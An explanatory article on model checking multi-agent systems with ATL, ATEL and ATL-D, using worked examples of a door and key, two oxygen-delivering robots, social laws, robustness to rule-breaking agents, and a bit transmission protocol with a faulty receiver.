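# Model checking whether AI agents keep to their permissions and obligations

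## Agents, permissions, obligations and model checking explained

Model checking is an automatic procedure that decides whether a formula holds in a mathematical model of a system. Engineers use it mostly to find faults in hardware and software designs, for example by checking whether a processor can become permanently blocked from a memory cell. Researchers have extended it to multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs, machines or people act in the same environment. They use it to check what each agent can bring about, alone or with others, what each agent knows, and whether all the agents keep to the rules set for them.

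*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002; first version 1997) introduced the logic of the same name (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can bring about over time. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) added operators for knowledge to form alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL).

### A door, a key and two agents

A simple example has a locked door, one key and two agents, a and b. A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. This example needs three states. In q0 the door is shut and b has the key. In q1 the door is shut and a has the key. In q2 the door is open.

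An action is something that one agent can do in a given state. In q0, agent a can take or wait, and agent b can offer or keep. They choose at the same time, and the pair of choices is a joint action. If a takes while b offers, the system moves to q1. The other three pairs leave it in q0. In q1, a has the key and can turn it (moving the system to q2), return it (moving back to q0) or wait (staying in q1), while b can only wait. In q2, both agents can only wait, and the door stays open.

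This is already a complete concurrent game structure, the kind of model on which ATL works. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, write one as a tuple

M = ⟨Agt, St, Act, d, o, V⟩

where Agt is the set of agents, St the set of states and Act the set of actions. The function d gives the actions each agent has in each state, o gives the next state for each state and joint action, and V lists the basic facts that are true in each state. The door has two agents, three states and eight transitions. Note that o leaves nothing to chance: once everybody has chosen, the next state follows. If a cannot foresee what will happen, that is only because a does not control what b does. A designer who wants to include the weather, or a user, or an attacker, adds another agent to stand for it.

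A model checker takes such a structure, a formula and usually a starting state, and returns yes or no. It can also return the set of all states in which the formula is true. When a property that should hold on every run is false, a checker can return a counterexample, which is a run of the system on which the property fails. For example, it is false that the door stays shut for ever from q0, and the counterexample has two steps. First a takes the key as b offers it, then a turns it. A designer can follow those steps to see whether the fault lies in the system or in the model of it.

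A positive result means the property holds in every run of the model, including runs no tester would have thought to try. Large systems are difficult to check because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state-space explosion. A system with r yes-or-no variables can have 2^r states, so thirty variables allow more than a billion.

### Four formulas

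ATL formulas combine basic facts with "not", "and", "or" and a few operators for time. F means "at some time, now or later", G means "always from now on" and X means "in the next state". A coalition, written in double angle brackets, goes before these time operators. A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, whether one agent, all of them or none.

The meaning of the brackets depends on the notion of a strategy, a rule that fixes an agent's action in each state or after each history of states. Write out(q, s_A) for the set of all paths that can arise from state q when the members of coalition A follow their joint strategy s_A and everybody else does anything at all. Then

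M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ if and only if there is a strategy s_A such that γ holds on every path in out(q, s_A).

So the coalition chooses its strategy first, and that strategy has to work however the other agents respond. For simple ATL formulas like this one, letting strategies depend on the past makes a difference only when agents can't see the whole state.

Let p stand for "the door is open". The table gives four formulas in words and lists the states of the door model where each is true.

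| Formula | Read aloud | True in |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | Agent a has a strategy that gets the door open sooner or later, whatever b does. | q1, q2 |
| ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F p | Agents a and b together have a strategy that gets the door open. | q0, q1, q2 |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬p | Whatever anybody does, the door is never open. | none |
| ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | Agent a has no strategy that guarantees that the door opens. | q0 |

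The checker finds these sets by working backwards from the goal, but with only three states you can see them by inspection. In q1, a only has to turn the key. In q0, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false because b can keep the key forever, however often a reaches for it. If b cooperates, two steps are enough to reach the goal from q0.

When the coalition contains every agent, as in ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F p, nobody is left to respond, so the formula is true if at least one run leads to an open door. When the coalition is empty, nobody has committed to anything, so the formula must hold on all runs. Alur and colleagues use a processor and its memory cell to show why the cases in between are useful. Older temporal logics could express that something happens on every run, or that a processor will get access if all the others help it ("collaborative possibility"). They could not express that the processor can get access no matter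 what the others do ("adversarial possibility"), which is closer to what the designers wanted to know.

In q0, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true, which means that agent a cannot force the door open alone. The door may still open, because ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F p is also true in q0, so a and b can open it together. Agent b cannot force it open alone either, since b cannot make a take the key. If an open door is the forbidden state, an auditor who examined the agents one at a time in q0 would find that neither can bring it about, yet the door could be open two steps later. The auditor should check ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬p, which is false in q0.

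Showing that one agent cannot bring about an outcome does not show that another agent can prevent it. In the door model, a cannot force the door open, and b can in fact keep it shut by never letting go of the key. But suppose the door had a different lock, which both agents push at the same time, each to the left or to the right, and which opens only if they push the same way. Then a cannot force the door open, because b might push the other way, and b cannot keep it shut, because a might happen to push the same way. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge make this point with two agents who each throw a die. One cannot make sure that the numbers differ, and the other cannot make sure that they match.

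### Knowing, and knowing which move to make

So far both agents have seen everything. Now suppose that before b hands over the key, it sets the lock to open either when the key is turned left or when it is turned right. Turning the key the wrong way jams the lock permanently. State q1 splits into two states, qL and qR, one for each setting. Agent b knows which state they are in, but agent a sees only that it has the key and that the door is shut.

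Write q ∼a q′ when agent a cannot tell q from q′. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, then defines K_a φ, "a knows that φ", as follows:

M, q ⊨ K_a φ if and only if φ is true in every state q′ with q ∼a q′.

In qL, agent a knows that the door is shut, because it is shut in qR too. The agent knows that the correct turn is either left or right, but not that it is left. There are also operators for groups, such as "distributed knowledge", which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Since b knows the setting, a and b have distributed knowledge of it.

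An example from van der Hoek and Wooldridge shows how to check what an agent knows. Two trains run on separate tracks that share a narrow tunnel, and a controller operates the lights. Each train can observe only its own local state. To find out whether a train in the tunnel knows that the other train is outside, one checks whether the other train is outside in every reachable state where the first is in the tunnel. This holds in all of those states, so the first train knows that the other is outside. A train that is away from the tunnel does not know where the other one is.

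This is a somewhat idealized kind of knowledge. An agent counts as knowing everything that follows from what it observes, however long it would take to work out. In the basic version, it also remembers only what its present state records. If agent a turns the key to the left and the door opens, any person in a's place would conclude that the lock had been set to the left, but in the model a knows this only if the designer made the states record it. Anyone using the checker to show that an agent does not know a secret has to take this into account.

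An ATEL formula can combine knowledge with ability. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge, for instance, express that if Bob knows the combination of a safe, he can open it for as long as nobody changes the combination. But putting knowledge and ability together has an awkward consequence in the lock example. Agent a can open the door by turning the key left in qL and right in qR, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true in both states. Those are exactly the states that a cannot tell apart, so K_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is also true, and a "knows that it can open the door" even though it does not know which way to turn the key.

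The strategy behind ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p prescribes left in one state and right in another, but a cannot follow it because a cannot tell the two states apart. Jamroga and Penczek name this as the most important conceptual problem with ATEL. Most of the proposed repairs accept only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart. Under a uniform strategy, a must turn the key left in both states, right in both, or not at all, and none of these opens the door from both. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a similar example, in which a robber faces two states that look alike but call for different actions. No uniform strategy guarantees him success, even with a good memory.

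Memory can help in other cases. If a wrong turn did no damage, an agent that remembers what it has tried could turn the key left and then right. An agent without memory would keep turning it the same way. So the person who writes the model has to decide what the agent sees and what it remembers.

Jamroga and Penczek describe two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring with three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. If only one robot pushes, the carriage moves. If both push or both wait, it stays put. Starting from position 0, and with a full view of the ring, robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 on its own by waiting in position 0 and pushing in position 2. But the robot sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same in positions 0 and 2. So this strategy is not uniform, and no uniform strategy keeps the carriage out of position 1. A safety check in plain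 ATL would pass even though this robot cannot guarantee that the carriage stays out of position 1.

How strong an ability one should ask about depends on the rule. Jamroga and Penczek list four levels, each of which implies the ones before it:

1. There is some specification of behaviour that would work, whether or not the agent could carry it out.
2. There is a uniform strategy that in fact works from the present state.
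3. The agent knows that there is such a strategy.
4. There is a uniform strategy of which the agent knows that it works.

In qL, agent a has the first three levels. "Always turn left" is uniform and happens to work from qL, and a knows that one of the two turns must work. It lacks only the fourth level, which is what people usually mean by knowing how to do something. If a has a duty to open the door, the fourth level is the one to check, since it makes little sense to oblige an agent to do what it does not know how to do. That check is not enough for a prohibition, because an agent that lacks level 4 can still open the door by guessing. Checking also takes much more computation when strategies must be uniform.

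### Can, may, must and does

We can add rules for agent a to the earlier example of the simple lock with three states. Agent a may carry the key, but it must not turn the key and must give it back to b. In q1, a is able to open the door but has no permission to do so, and it has an obligation to return the key. It may actually do neither, since it can also wait.

An agent can also have permission to do something without the ability to do it. For example, the owner might give agent a permission to open the door while agent b still has the key. An agent can also have both the permission and the ability without acting on them. In the railway protocol that Alur and colleagues use as an example, a controller grants a train permission to enter a gate, and the train can then enter or relinquish the permission.

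ATL has operators for "can" and ATEL adds operators for "knows", but neither has operators for "may" or "must", so the modeller has to put the rules into the model or the formula. One way to model a permission is to leave an agent only the actions it may take. Deleting "turn" from a's actions in q1 means that no run from q0 reaches q2, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬p becomes true. The other way is to keep the action and label the state it leads to "violation". Then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬violation is false, and the checker can return the run on which a breaks the rule. The first method shows whether the door stays shut provided that a keeps to its permissions, while the second shows whether a can break them.

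For obligations the deletion method is usually less attractive, because the interesting thing about a duty is that the agent might neglect it. Let k_a stand for "a has the key" and k_b for "b has the key". The formula

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (k_a → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F k_b)

means that whenever a has the key, b gets it back at some later time, on every run. In q0 it is false. One counterexample is the run on which a takes the key and then waits for ever. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F k_b is true in q1, which means that a can fulfil its duty there if it chooses to. Some logicians prefer a separate operator for "ought". Jamroga and Penczek mention deontic logic, the logic of obligation, as a relative of epistemic logic: both use a relation between states, and in the deontic case the relation stands for obligations where in the epistemic case it stands for what an agent cannot tell apart.

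Van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out that their logic can express that an agent is able to bring something about, but not that it will. If the agent's program is known, one can fix its strategy, remove every transition that the strategy would never use, and check all the paths that remain. Suppose a's program returns the key as soon as a gets it. With "turn" and "wait" removed from q1, the door never opens and b always gets the key back, so both rules hold. This result is about what a does, and it depends on the program being described accurately. When nobody can write down the agent's strategy, it is safer to leave in every action the agent might take and check all the runs, though this often produces violations that the real agent might never commit.

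### What a proof about the model leaves open

A model checker's proofs apply only to the model. Alur and colleagues define model checking as verifying a "finite-state abstraction" of a system against a specification. The result can fail to carry over to the actual door in three places.

The result depends partly on the model. If the model leaves out a second key or a window, the checker will report that the door stays shut or the room is safe without checking that way in. The result can be wrong in the same way if the model leaves out something the agents can see or remember.

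The formula can also be a source of error. The auditor who checked ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p had a good model and got a correct answer, but was wrong to conclude that the door would stay shut. Even ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬p is only about whether the door is open. If the owner cares whether a gets into the room, the model needs a fact for that, and the formula has to include it.

The last is the enforcement of the rules. Deleting "turn" from a's actions changes only the model, so the building still needs something to stop a from turning the key, such as a different lock, a guard, or a filter on the commands that a sends to its arm. The proof assumes, without evidence, that this safeguard works.

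## Two delivery robots: permissions granted and withdrawn

If an agent's permissions are the actions available to it in the model, as in the first version of the door rules, then granting a permission adds an action and withdrawing one deletes it. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) build a logic for such changes in *I Would If I Could* and apply it to two robots that carry an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder.

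The robots start in the salon and move around a ring of three places: the salon, the balcony and Bob's room. Robot 1 can go left or right, but Robot 2 cannot turn, so it can only go left. The tank is heavy and moves only when both robots pull it in the same direction.

| Tank is in | Both go left | Both go right | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | Balcony | Bob's room | Salon |
| Balcony | Bob's room | Salon | Balcony |
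| Bob's room | Salon | Balcony | Bob's room |

Since robot 2 lacks "right", the tank can only go left or stay put for now, and robot 1 decides which. The model still contains an outcome for every combination of actions, even those that need an action robot 2 lacks. Galimullin and colleagues treat these as disabled transitions, which a grant can enable. So the designer has to know in advance what would happen to the tank if robot 2 could go right.

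### Working backwards from Bob's room

Suppose Bob's carer wants to know whether the two robots together can bring him the tank. In ATL this is ⟨⟨r1,r2⟩⟩F atBob. The standard algorithm, which Jamroga sets out in full, starts from the goal and works backwards. It needs one auxiliary function:

Pre(A, X) is the set of states in which coalition A has a joint action that takes the system into X at the next step, whatever the other agents do.

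To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true, the checker starts with the states where p is true, adds Pre of that set, and repeats until nothing new comes in. For the two robots this goes as follows:

1. The starting set is {Bob's room}.
2. Pre({r1,r2}, {Bob's room}) contains the balcony, because both robots can go left from there. It also contains Bob's room itself, where robot 1 can hold the tank by going right. The set is now {Bob's room, balcony}.
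3. From the salon both robots can go left to the balcony, so the salon comes in too.
4. Another round adds nothing, so the formula is true in all three places.

If the checker records which joint action led it to add each state, it produces a strategy as well as an answer. Here the strategy is to go left until the tank arrives, which takes two steps from the salon, crossing the balcony.

Checking a different coalition changes only Pre. Robot 1 alone gives the same sets, because robot 2 can only go left. Robot 2 alone cannot get the tank to Bob's room. Even when the tank is on the balcony, one step away, robot 1 may go right and hold it there, so Pre({r2}, {Bob's room}) is empty.

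For "always", the checker starts with every state where the property holds and removes states in rounds. Oxygen tanks should stay out of the heat, and the balcony is warm, so one formula to check is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬warm, "whatever anybody does, the tank is never in a warm place". The starting set is {salon, Bob's room}. The first round removes the salon, since both robots may go left from there to the balcony. It keeps Bob's room, because from there the tank can only stay or go to the salon. The second round removes Bob's room too, because the salon is no longer in the set. The set is now empty, so the formula is false in every state.

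With robot 1 as the coalition, every state remains. Robot 1 can go right forever, which holds the tank in place. It can therefore keep the tank off the balcony, but nothing in the model forces it to.

Jamroga runs the same algorithm on a model with twelve states, in which three workers load, fuel and fly a rocket that carries cargo between London and Paris. Workers 1 and 3 can get the cargo to Paris from all twelve states, but workers 1 and 2 can from only eight. Acting alone, worker 3 can keep the cargo in Paris forever from one state, where the cargo is already there and the rocket is in London with an empty fuel tank.

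### Granting "right" and withdrawing "left"

The logic of Galimullin and colleagues is ATL with dynamic actions, or ATL-D. It adds three constructions to ATL:

- has(a, α) means that agent a has action α in the present state.
- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ holds once the agents in A have received action α in every state where φ is true.
- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ means that ψ holds once the agents in A have lost action α in every state where φ is true.

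The condition φ refers to the model as it was before the change. The condition ⊤ is true everywhere, so [⊤ : right → {r2}]⁺ gives robot 2 the action "right" in all three places. Both robots can now go right from the salon directly into Bob's room. The salon therefore belongs to the new Pre({r1,r2}, {Bob's room}), and ⟨⟨r1,r2⟩⟩X atBob, which used to be false there, is now true.

They can still take the tank over the balcony, though. Galimullin and colleagues deal with this by withdrawing "left" from robot 1 everywhere outside Bob's room:

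[⊤ : right → {r2}]⁺ [¬atBob : left → {r1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ atBob R ¬warm

R stands for "release". The part after the updates means that, whatever anybody does, the tank stays out of the warm at least until it has been in Bob's room. The checker computes this like "always", except that it never removes a state where atBob is true. It starts with the set {salon, Bob's room}. In the salon, robot 1 can now only go right, so the tank either moves to Bob's room or stays in the salon. Both states are in the set, so the checker keeps the salon, and the formula is true there.

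Both updates are necessary. With the withdrawal alone, robot 1 could only go right in the salon and robot 2 could only go left, so the tank would be safe but Bob would never get it.

Rerunning the algorithm for single robots shows a side effect of the updates. Before them, only robot 1 could deliver the tank on its own, and now only robot 2 can. Outside Bob's room, robot 1 is permitted only "right", so robot 2 decides whether the tank moves. Robot 2 is permitted to go left for ever, in which case Bob never gets the tank, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F atBob is false in the salon. The new permissions guarantee that the tank avoids the balcony on the way to Bob but not that it ever reaches him, so a carer who wants both guarantees has to check each separately.

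No formula of plain ATL can express the effect of a grant. Galimullin and colleagues prove this with two small one-agent models, and the idea carries over to the robots. A second model could differ from the first in that "right" would leave the tank standing even if both robots chose it. As long as robot 2 lacks the action, the two models behave identically, so every ATL formula has the same truth value in both. They behave differently only once robot 2 is granted "right". ATL cannot express withdrawals either, in this case because its formulas never mention actions by name.

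### The rule that an agent keeps at least one action

A path in a concurrent game structure never ends, so each agent needs at least one available action in every state. ATL-D ensures this with a rule that logicians call reasonableness. If a withdrawal would remove all of an agent's actions in a state, the agent keeps all of them there.

The rule can keep a prohibition from taking effect. In the original model, robot 2 has permission only for "left". If an administrator withdraws "left" from it everywhere, the update changes nothing. Robot 2 goes on moving left, and the checker evaluates the rest of the formula on the unchanged model. The rule also makes the order of updates matter. If robot 2 first receives "right" and then loses "left", it ends up with only "right". If the withdrawal comes first, it has no effect, and robot 2 has both permissions after the grant.

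Galimullin and colleagues considered removing only some of the actions in such cases, but that would require ranking which to remove first. In the meantime, a designer can check has(r2, left) after the update to see whether the withdrawal took effect. As a further precaution, the designer can give every agent a harmless "wait" action that no update affects. The robots in the example have no such action, and robot 1 can hold the tank only by pulling against its partner.

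### Checking a change and finding one

Checking an ATL-D formula takes little more work than checking an ATL formula. When the algorithm reaches an update, it finds the states where the condition holds, edits the lists of available actions there, and continues with the edited model. It creates at most as many edited models as the formula has symbols. Galimullin and colleagues conclude that model checking ATL-D is P-complete. The time needed is therefore bounded by a fixed power of the size of the model and the formula, and the problem is among the hardest with such a bound.

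The hardness comes from ATL itself. Jamroga derives it from a known P-complete problem about graphs with "or" nodes and "and" nodes. Player 1 picks the next node at each "or" node, and an opponent picks it at each "and" node. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F p is true exactly when player 1 can force the game to a given node.

Jamroga also warns that these bounds are relative to the number of transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with two actions each need four transitions per place, or twelve in all. Twenty such robots in the same three places would need more than three million. ATL-D does not reduce this number, since it records the disabled transitions too.

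Finding a suitable change is harder than checking one. The bounded update existence problem is to decide, given a model, a state, a goal and a number n, whether some sequence of grants and withdrawals of size at most n makes the goal true. Galimullin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. The short half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, because a checker can confirm in polynomial time that a proposed sequence works.

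The other half of the proof encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, as a question about permissions. A 3SAT instance is a list of clauses, such as "p1 or p2 or p3" and "not p1 or not p3 or p4", that must all be made true at once. The model has a single agent and one state for each variable. Two disabled actions lead out of that state, one to a "true" state and one to a "false" state. Granting the first action sets the variable to true, and granting the second sets it to false. The goal formula requires that in each clause the agent can pick a part whose variable can lead to the value that part needs but not the opposite value. A suitable set of grants exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. In the example, making p2 and p4 true satisfies both clauses, so two grants are enough. For withdrawals, the proof starts with both actions enabled and takes one of them away.

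No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The two-robot case is still easy, because each robot has permission for "left", "right" or both in each of the three places, which makes 3⁶ = 729 arrangements, and a computer can try them all. With ten places there would be about 3.5 billion. These are worst-case figures, and a particular building's structure may make the search short. But checking a change that an administrator has already proposed is much easier than having the computer find one.

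The bound n is there because big changes to a working system are often costly or impossible. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argued earlier for small changes in *Conservative Social Laws*. They expect agents to accept a set of rules more readily if it departs as little as possible from the status quo.

### Social laws

A social law is a set of prohibitions on actions in given states, meant to ensure that a stated goal holds. The idea goes back to Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995). *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) formulates it in ATL. There, a law is a pair (φ, η), where φ is the goal and η lists, for each action and agent, the states in which that agent may not take that action. The law is effective if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ is true in the model left after deleting all transitions that use a forbidden action.

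ATL-D reproduces this with withdrawals alone. The only obstacle is that η specifies states directly, while an update selects them with a formula, and two states may satisfy exactly the same formulas. Galimullin and colleagues therefore give every state a unique label. Each entry in η then becomes one withdrawal, and they show that the law is effective exactly when the corresponding ATL-D formula is true.

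*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) uses a version of social laws that is closer to ATL-D, because each law states the condition under which an agent may take an action. For example, the law "Robot 1 may go left only in Bob's room" translates into withdrawing "left" from Robot 1 wherever atBob is false. The condition can be any ATL formula, so a law can depend on what agents are able to do as well as on where they are. A robot might be allowed to put the tank down only where its partner can still reach Bob.

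Such conditions could in principle be so long that even writing down a law might take too much time. Galimullin and Kuijer rule this out by proving that if some formula separates two states, a reasonably short one does too. Finding a law therefore stays NP-complete, as it was for the simpler laws of 1995. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) found a comparable gap in a related logic. The complexity of checking there ranges from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard (at least exponential time in the worst case), depending partly on whether the laws named in a formula come with a definition.

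Social laws can only forbid actions. Unless robot 2 is permitted the action "right", the only way out of the salon is over the balcony, so no set of prohibitions could have got the tank to Bob by the cool route.

The rules also attach to states, so an action forbidden in a state now is forbidden whenever the system returns to that state. Suppose the carer wants robot 1 to avoid "left" until the first delivery and to move freely afterwards. The tank may be back in the salon by then, and the model has only one state for the tank being in the salon, so "left" would still be forbidden there. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) handles such cases by giving the rules a state of their own, which changes as the system runs.

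In the example, a producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking. A fixed rule can exclude the first customer, the second, or neither. Under the first two rules, one customer is never served, and under the third, the producer may still choose the same customer every time. A rule that keeps track of whose turn it is ensures that both are served. Finding such a rule is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

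### What a grant tells the robots

Both robots have known where they were so far, but Galimullin and colleagues then limit what they can sense. Robot 1 detects the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it cannot tell the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 has a thermometer, so it recognises the balcony but cannot tell the salon from Bob's room. The extended logic, ATEL-D, adds the knowledge operator K and lets each update specify a second group of agents who learn about it.

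The tank is in the salon again, and the goal is to reach Bob in one step. If the administrator gives robot 2 the action "right" everywhere and tells both robots, they learn nothing about where they are, because the condition ⊤ is true in every place. They should go right from the salon and left from the balcony, but robot 1 doesn't know which of the two it is in. Galimullin and colleagues conclude that the robots still cannot reach Bob in one step.

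This conclusion requires the strongest of the four levels of ability, at which the agents know that their strategy works. Read literally, the definition in *I Would If I Could* requires only a uniform strategy that succeeds on every path from the actual state. "Always go right" meets this requirement in the salon. The two readings therefore give opposite answers here, and anyone who implements ATEL-D has to choose between them. The rest of the example makes sense only under the stronger reading.

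Next, the administrator grants "right" to robot 2 only outside Bob's room. In the salon, robot 2 finds that it can go right, which it could not do in Bob's room, so it learns that it is in the salon. In this logic, agents always know which actions they have, so robot 2 can tell two places apart if its actions differ between them. After an update with condition φ, every agent who receives or loses the action, and every agent on the list to be informed, can distinguish any state where φ is true from any state where it is false. Robot 1 neither receives the action nor is informed, so it still cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and the tank does not move.

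The third attempt grants "right" to robot 2 wherever the tank is neither with Bob nor somewhere warm, and tells robot 1 about the grant as well. Only the salon fits that description, so both robots now know where they are, and they go right. Before the grant, each robot knows that it can't reach Bob in one step but could after this grant. Galimullin and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this knowledge to ask the administrator for the grant.

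The same mechanism can reveal information the administrator wants to keep private. If the administrator withdraws an action only where a secret condition holds, the affected agent learns whether the condition holds. In the logic as defined, this happens even when the reasonableness rule blocks the withdrawal, or when an agent receives an action it already had. Galimullin and colleagues also describe a variant in which agents infer whether the condition holds from the actions they end up with.

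Model checking ATEL-D is in the complexity class Δ₂ᴾ, as it is for ATEL with uniform strategies. Unless P equals NP, this problem is harder than those in P, because the checker has to search for a uniform strategy, whereas for plain ATL it can build a strategy by working backwards.

### If a robot goes left anyway

Robot 2 originally lacked "right" because it could not turn, while robot 1 lacks "left" after the update because somebody has forbidden it. The model represents both cases the same way, but they are very different in the real house. Robot 2 still cannot turn if it is given permission to go right, and forbidding robot 1 to go left does not stop it.

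As with the door, the result about the balcony therefore depends on a safeguard in the house or on robot 1's obedience, and the edited model cannot represent a breach. Suppose the carer adds the rule "whenever robot 1 goes left outside Bob's room, an alarm sounds". The checker will report that the rule holds even if the house has no alarm, because robot 1 never goes left there in the model.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, whose rules are hard constraints. They sketch a softer version that leaves every action available and assigns it a cost for each agent. Robot 1 could then go left in the salon but would incur a cost. They leave the details to future work, including a language for stating goals about costs. The cost protects the tank only if robot 1 takes it into account, so this approach replaces the assumption that agents obey with an assumption about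 their goals.

Another approach is to work out how many agents have to obey. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) call compliance one of the most important issues with social laws and one of the most ignored. They point out that agents can break a rule by accident, for instance when a message fails to arrive. In the Dagstuhl version of the paper, they study three measures of robustness: which agents' compliance is necessary or sufficient for the goal, what proportion of agents must comply, and which logical formula describes the conditions for success. The journal version, *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2010), adds a logic for stating these properties.

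We can try all three on the robots. Suppose robot 2 has received "right", and the law now forbids both robots to go left outside Bob's room. To find out what happens when only some of them comply, we can delete the forbidden action for those robots alone and run the checker from the salon.

| Robots that comply | Tank stays off the balcony until it has been with Bob | Tank is certain to reach Bob |
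|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Robot 1 only | Yes | No |
| Robot 2 only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Either robot's compliance is enough to keep the tank cool, so neither robot's is necessary. Half of the agents must comply, and the formula is "robot 1 complies or robot 2 complies". Both must comply for the tank to reach Bob. The earlier law restricted only robot 1, so it depended entirely on that robot. Forbidding "left" to robot 2 as well prevents a single disobedient or broken robot from getting the tank onto the balcony, though it looks redundant as long as robot 1 complies. ATL-D can express each row of the table as a separate formula, but the number of rows doubles with every additional agent, so this takes a lot of computation for large groups.

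This analysis lets a robot outside the complying group do anything, so the results also cover a robot that breaks the rule only occasionally. They don't cover what should happen after a breach. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring behaviour, assessing the type of disobedience, and only then deciding how to respond. Some disobedience would bring a sanction but also count as a sign that the rule needs reform, while trolls would be sanctioned and have no say in the reform. To check such arrangements, a designer needs the other method from the door example, which keeps the forbidden moves and labels them as violations.

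## A message protocol with a faulty receiver: obligations as correct behaviour

If a model includes the forbidden moves, a designer can check what is still true after an agent breaks a rule. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* develops a logic for this and applies it to the bit transmission problem, a standard example from distributed computing.

A sender S tries to communicate one bit to a receiver R over a channel that can lose messages but never alters them. The channel can lose a message in one direction while delivering one in the other. S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R sends nothing until it receives the bit, and then sends acknowledgements forever.

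If R follows this protocol, an acknowledgement proves that R has the bit. Lomuscio and Sergot asked how much S still knows if R might send an acknowledgement before receiving anything.

### What the sender knows after an acknowledgement

Their models are interpreted systems, in which each agent has its own local states. A local state contains all the information the agent has. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004), in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, set up the example as follows:

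- S has four local states. In 0 and 1 it is still sending that bit, and in (0, ack) and (1, ack) it has received an acknowledgement.
- R has three local states: ε, in which it has received nothing, and 0 and 1, in which it has received that bit.
- The channel is a third agent. Its local state records which messages S and R have just sent. In every state it can deliver both messages, only the one from S, only the one from R, or neither.

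A global state consists of one local state for each agent. As with the trains in the tunnel, an agent cannot tell two global states apart if its own local state is the same in both.

R enters local state 0 only when a 0 arrives, so in that state it knows the bit. S gets an acknowledgement only if R has sent one, and a correct R sends one only when it has the bit. Let recack stand for "S has received an acknowledgement". Then the formula

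recack → K_S (K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1))

is true in every reachable state: after an acknowledgement, S knows that R knows the bit. R does not know that S knows this, because R never finds out whether any of its acknowledgements got through.

Raimondi and Lomuscio then model a faulty R, which can also send an acknowledgement in ε. They add three local states for it, (0, f), (1, f) and (ε, f), where f means that R has broken the protocol at some point. In a single step, S can send a 0 while R sends a false acknowledgement, and the channel can lose the 0 and deliver the acknowledgement. S is then in (0, ack) and stops sending, while R is in (ε, f) and does not know the bit.

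The formula is false in this state. It is also false in every other state where S has an acknowledgement, even on runs where R has followed the protocol throughout, because S's local state is the same whether the acknowledgement was true or false. So S loses its knowledge merely because R could commit the fault.

If R may instead fail to acknowledge a bit it has received, S may have to wait longer, but any acknowledgement that arrives still proves that R has the bit. Using their model checker on both versions, Raimondi and Lomuscio found the formula true for the receiver that omits acknowledgements and false for the one that sends them too early.

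The printed protocol for the second receiver doesn't fit that result. It allows R only to stay silent in ε, so a false acknowledgement could never occur and the formula would be true. This is presumably a misprint, and the version given to the checker must have included the missing action. But a designer who made the same mistake in the model itself would get a proof that S can rely on acknowledgements from a receiver that sends false ones.

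### Knowledge that depends on someone else's good behaviour

Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into green ones, which are correct, and red ones, which are not. For the receiver that may send false acknowledgements, ε, 0 and 1 are green and the three states marked f are red. A model with this division is a deontic interpreted system. It gives a meaning to two new operators:

M, g ⊨ O_i φ if and only if φ is true in every reachable global state in which i's local state is green.

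M, g ⊨ K̂_i^j φ if and only if φ is true in every reachable global state that i cannot tell apart from g and in which j's local state is green.

The first means "whenever i is functioning correctly, φ". The second expresses what i knows on the assumption that j is functioning correctly. With it, the claim about acknowledgements becomes true again:

recack → K̂_S^R (K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1))

In every state where S has an acknowledgement, either R has the bit or R has sent a false acknowledgement. In the second case R is red, so K̂_S^R excludes the state, and R has the bit in all the states that remain. Similarly, "if S has an acknowledgement, R has received the bit" is true with O_R in front of it, though it is no longer true in general.

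K̂_S^R φ means "S knows that if R is functioning correctly, then φ". S can have this conditional knowledge even when φ is false. For example, after a false acknowledgement, S knows that if R is functioning correctly, R has the bit, but R doesn't have it. If S could tell that R had failed, S would consider no green state possible, and K̂_S^R φ would be true for every φ, including contradictions. This cannot happen in the present model, because S never learns whether R has failed. In a model where it can, the designer should also check that S still considers it possible that R is correct.

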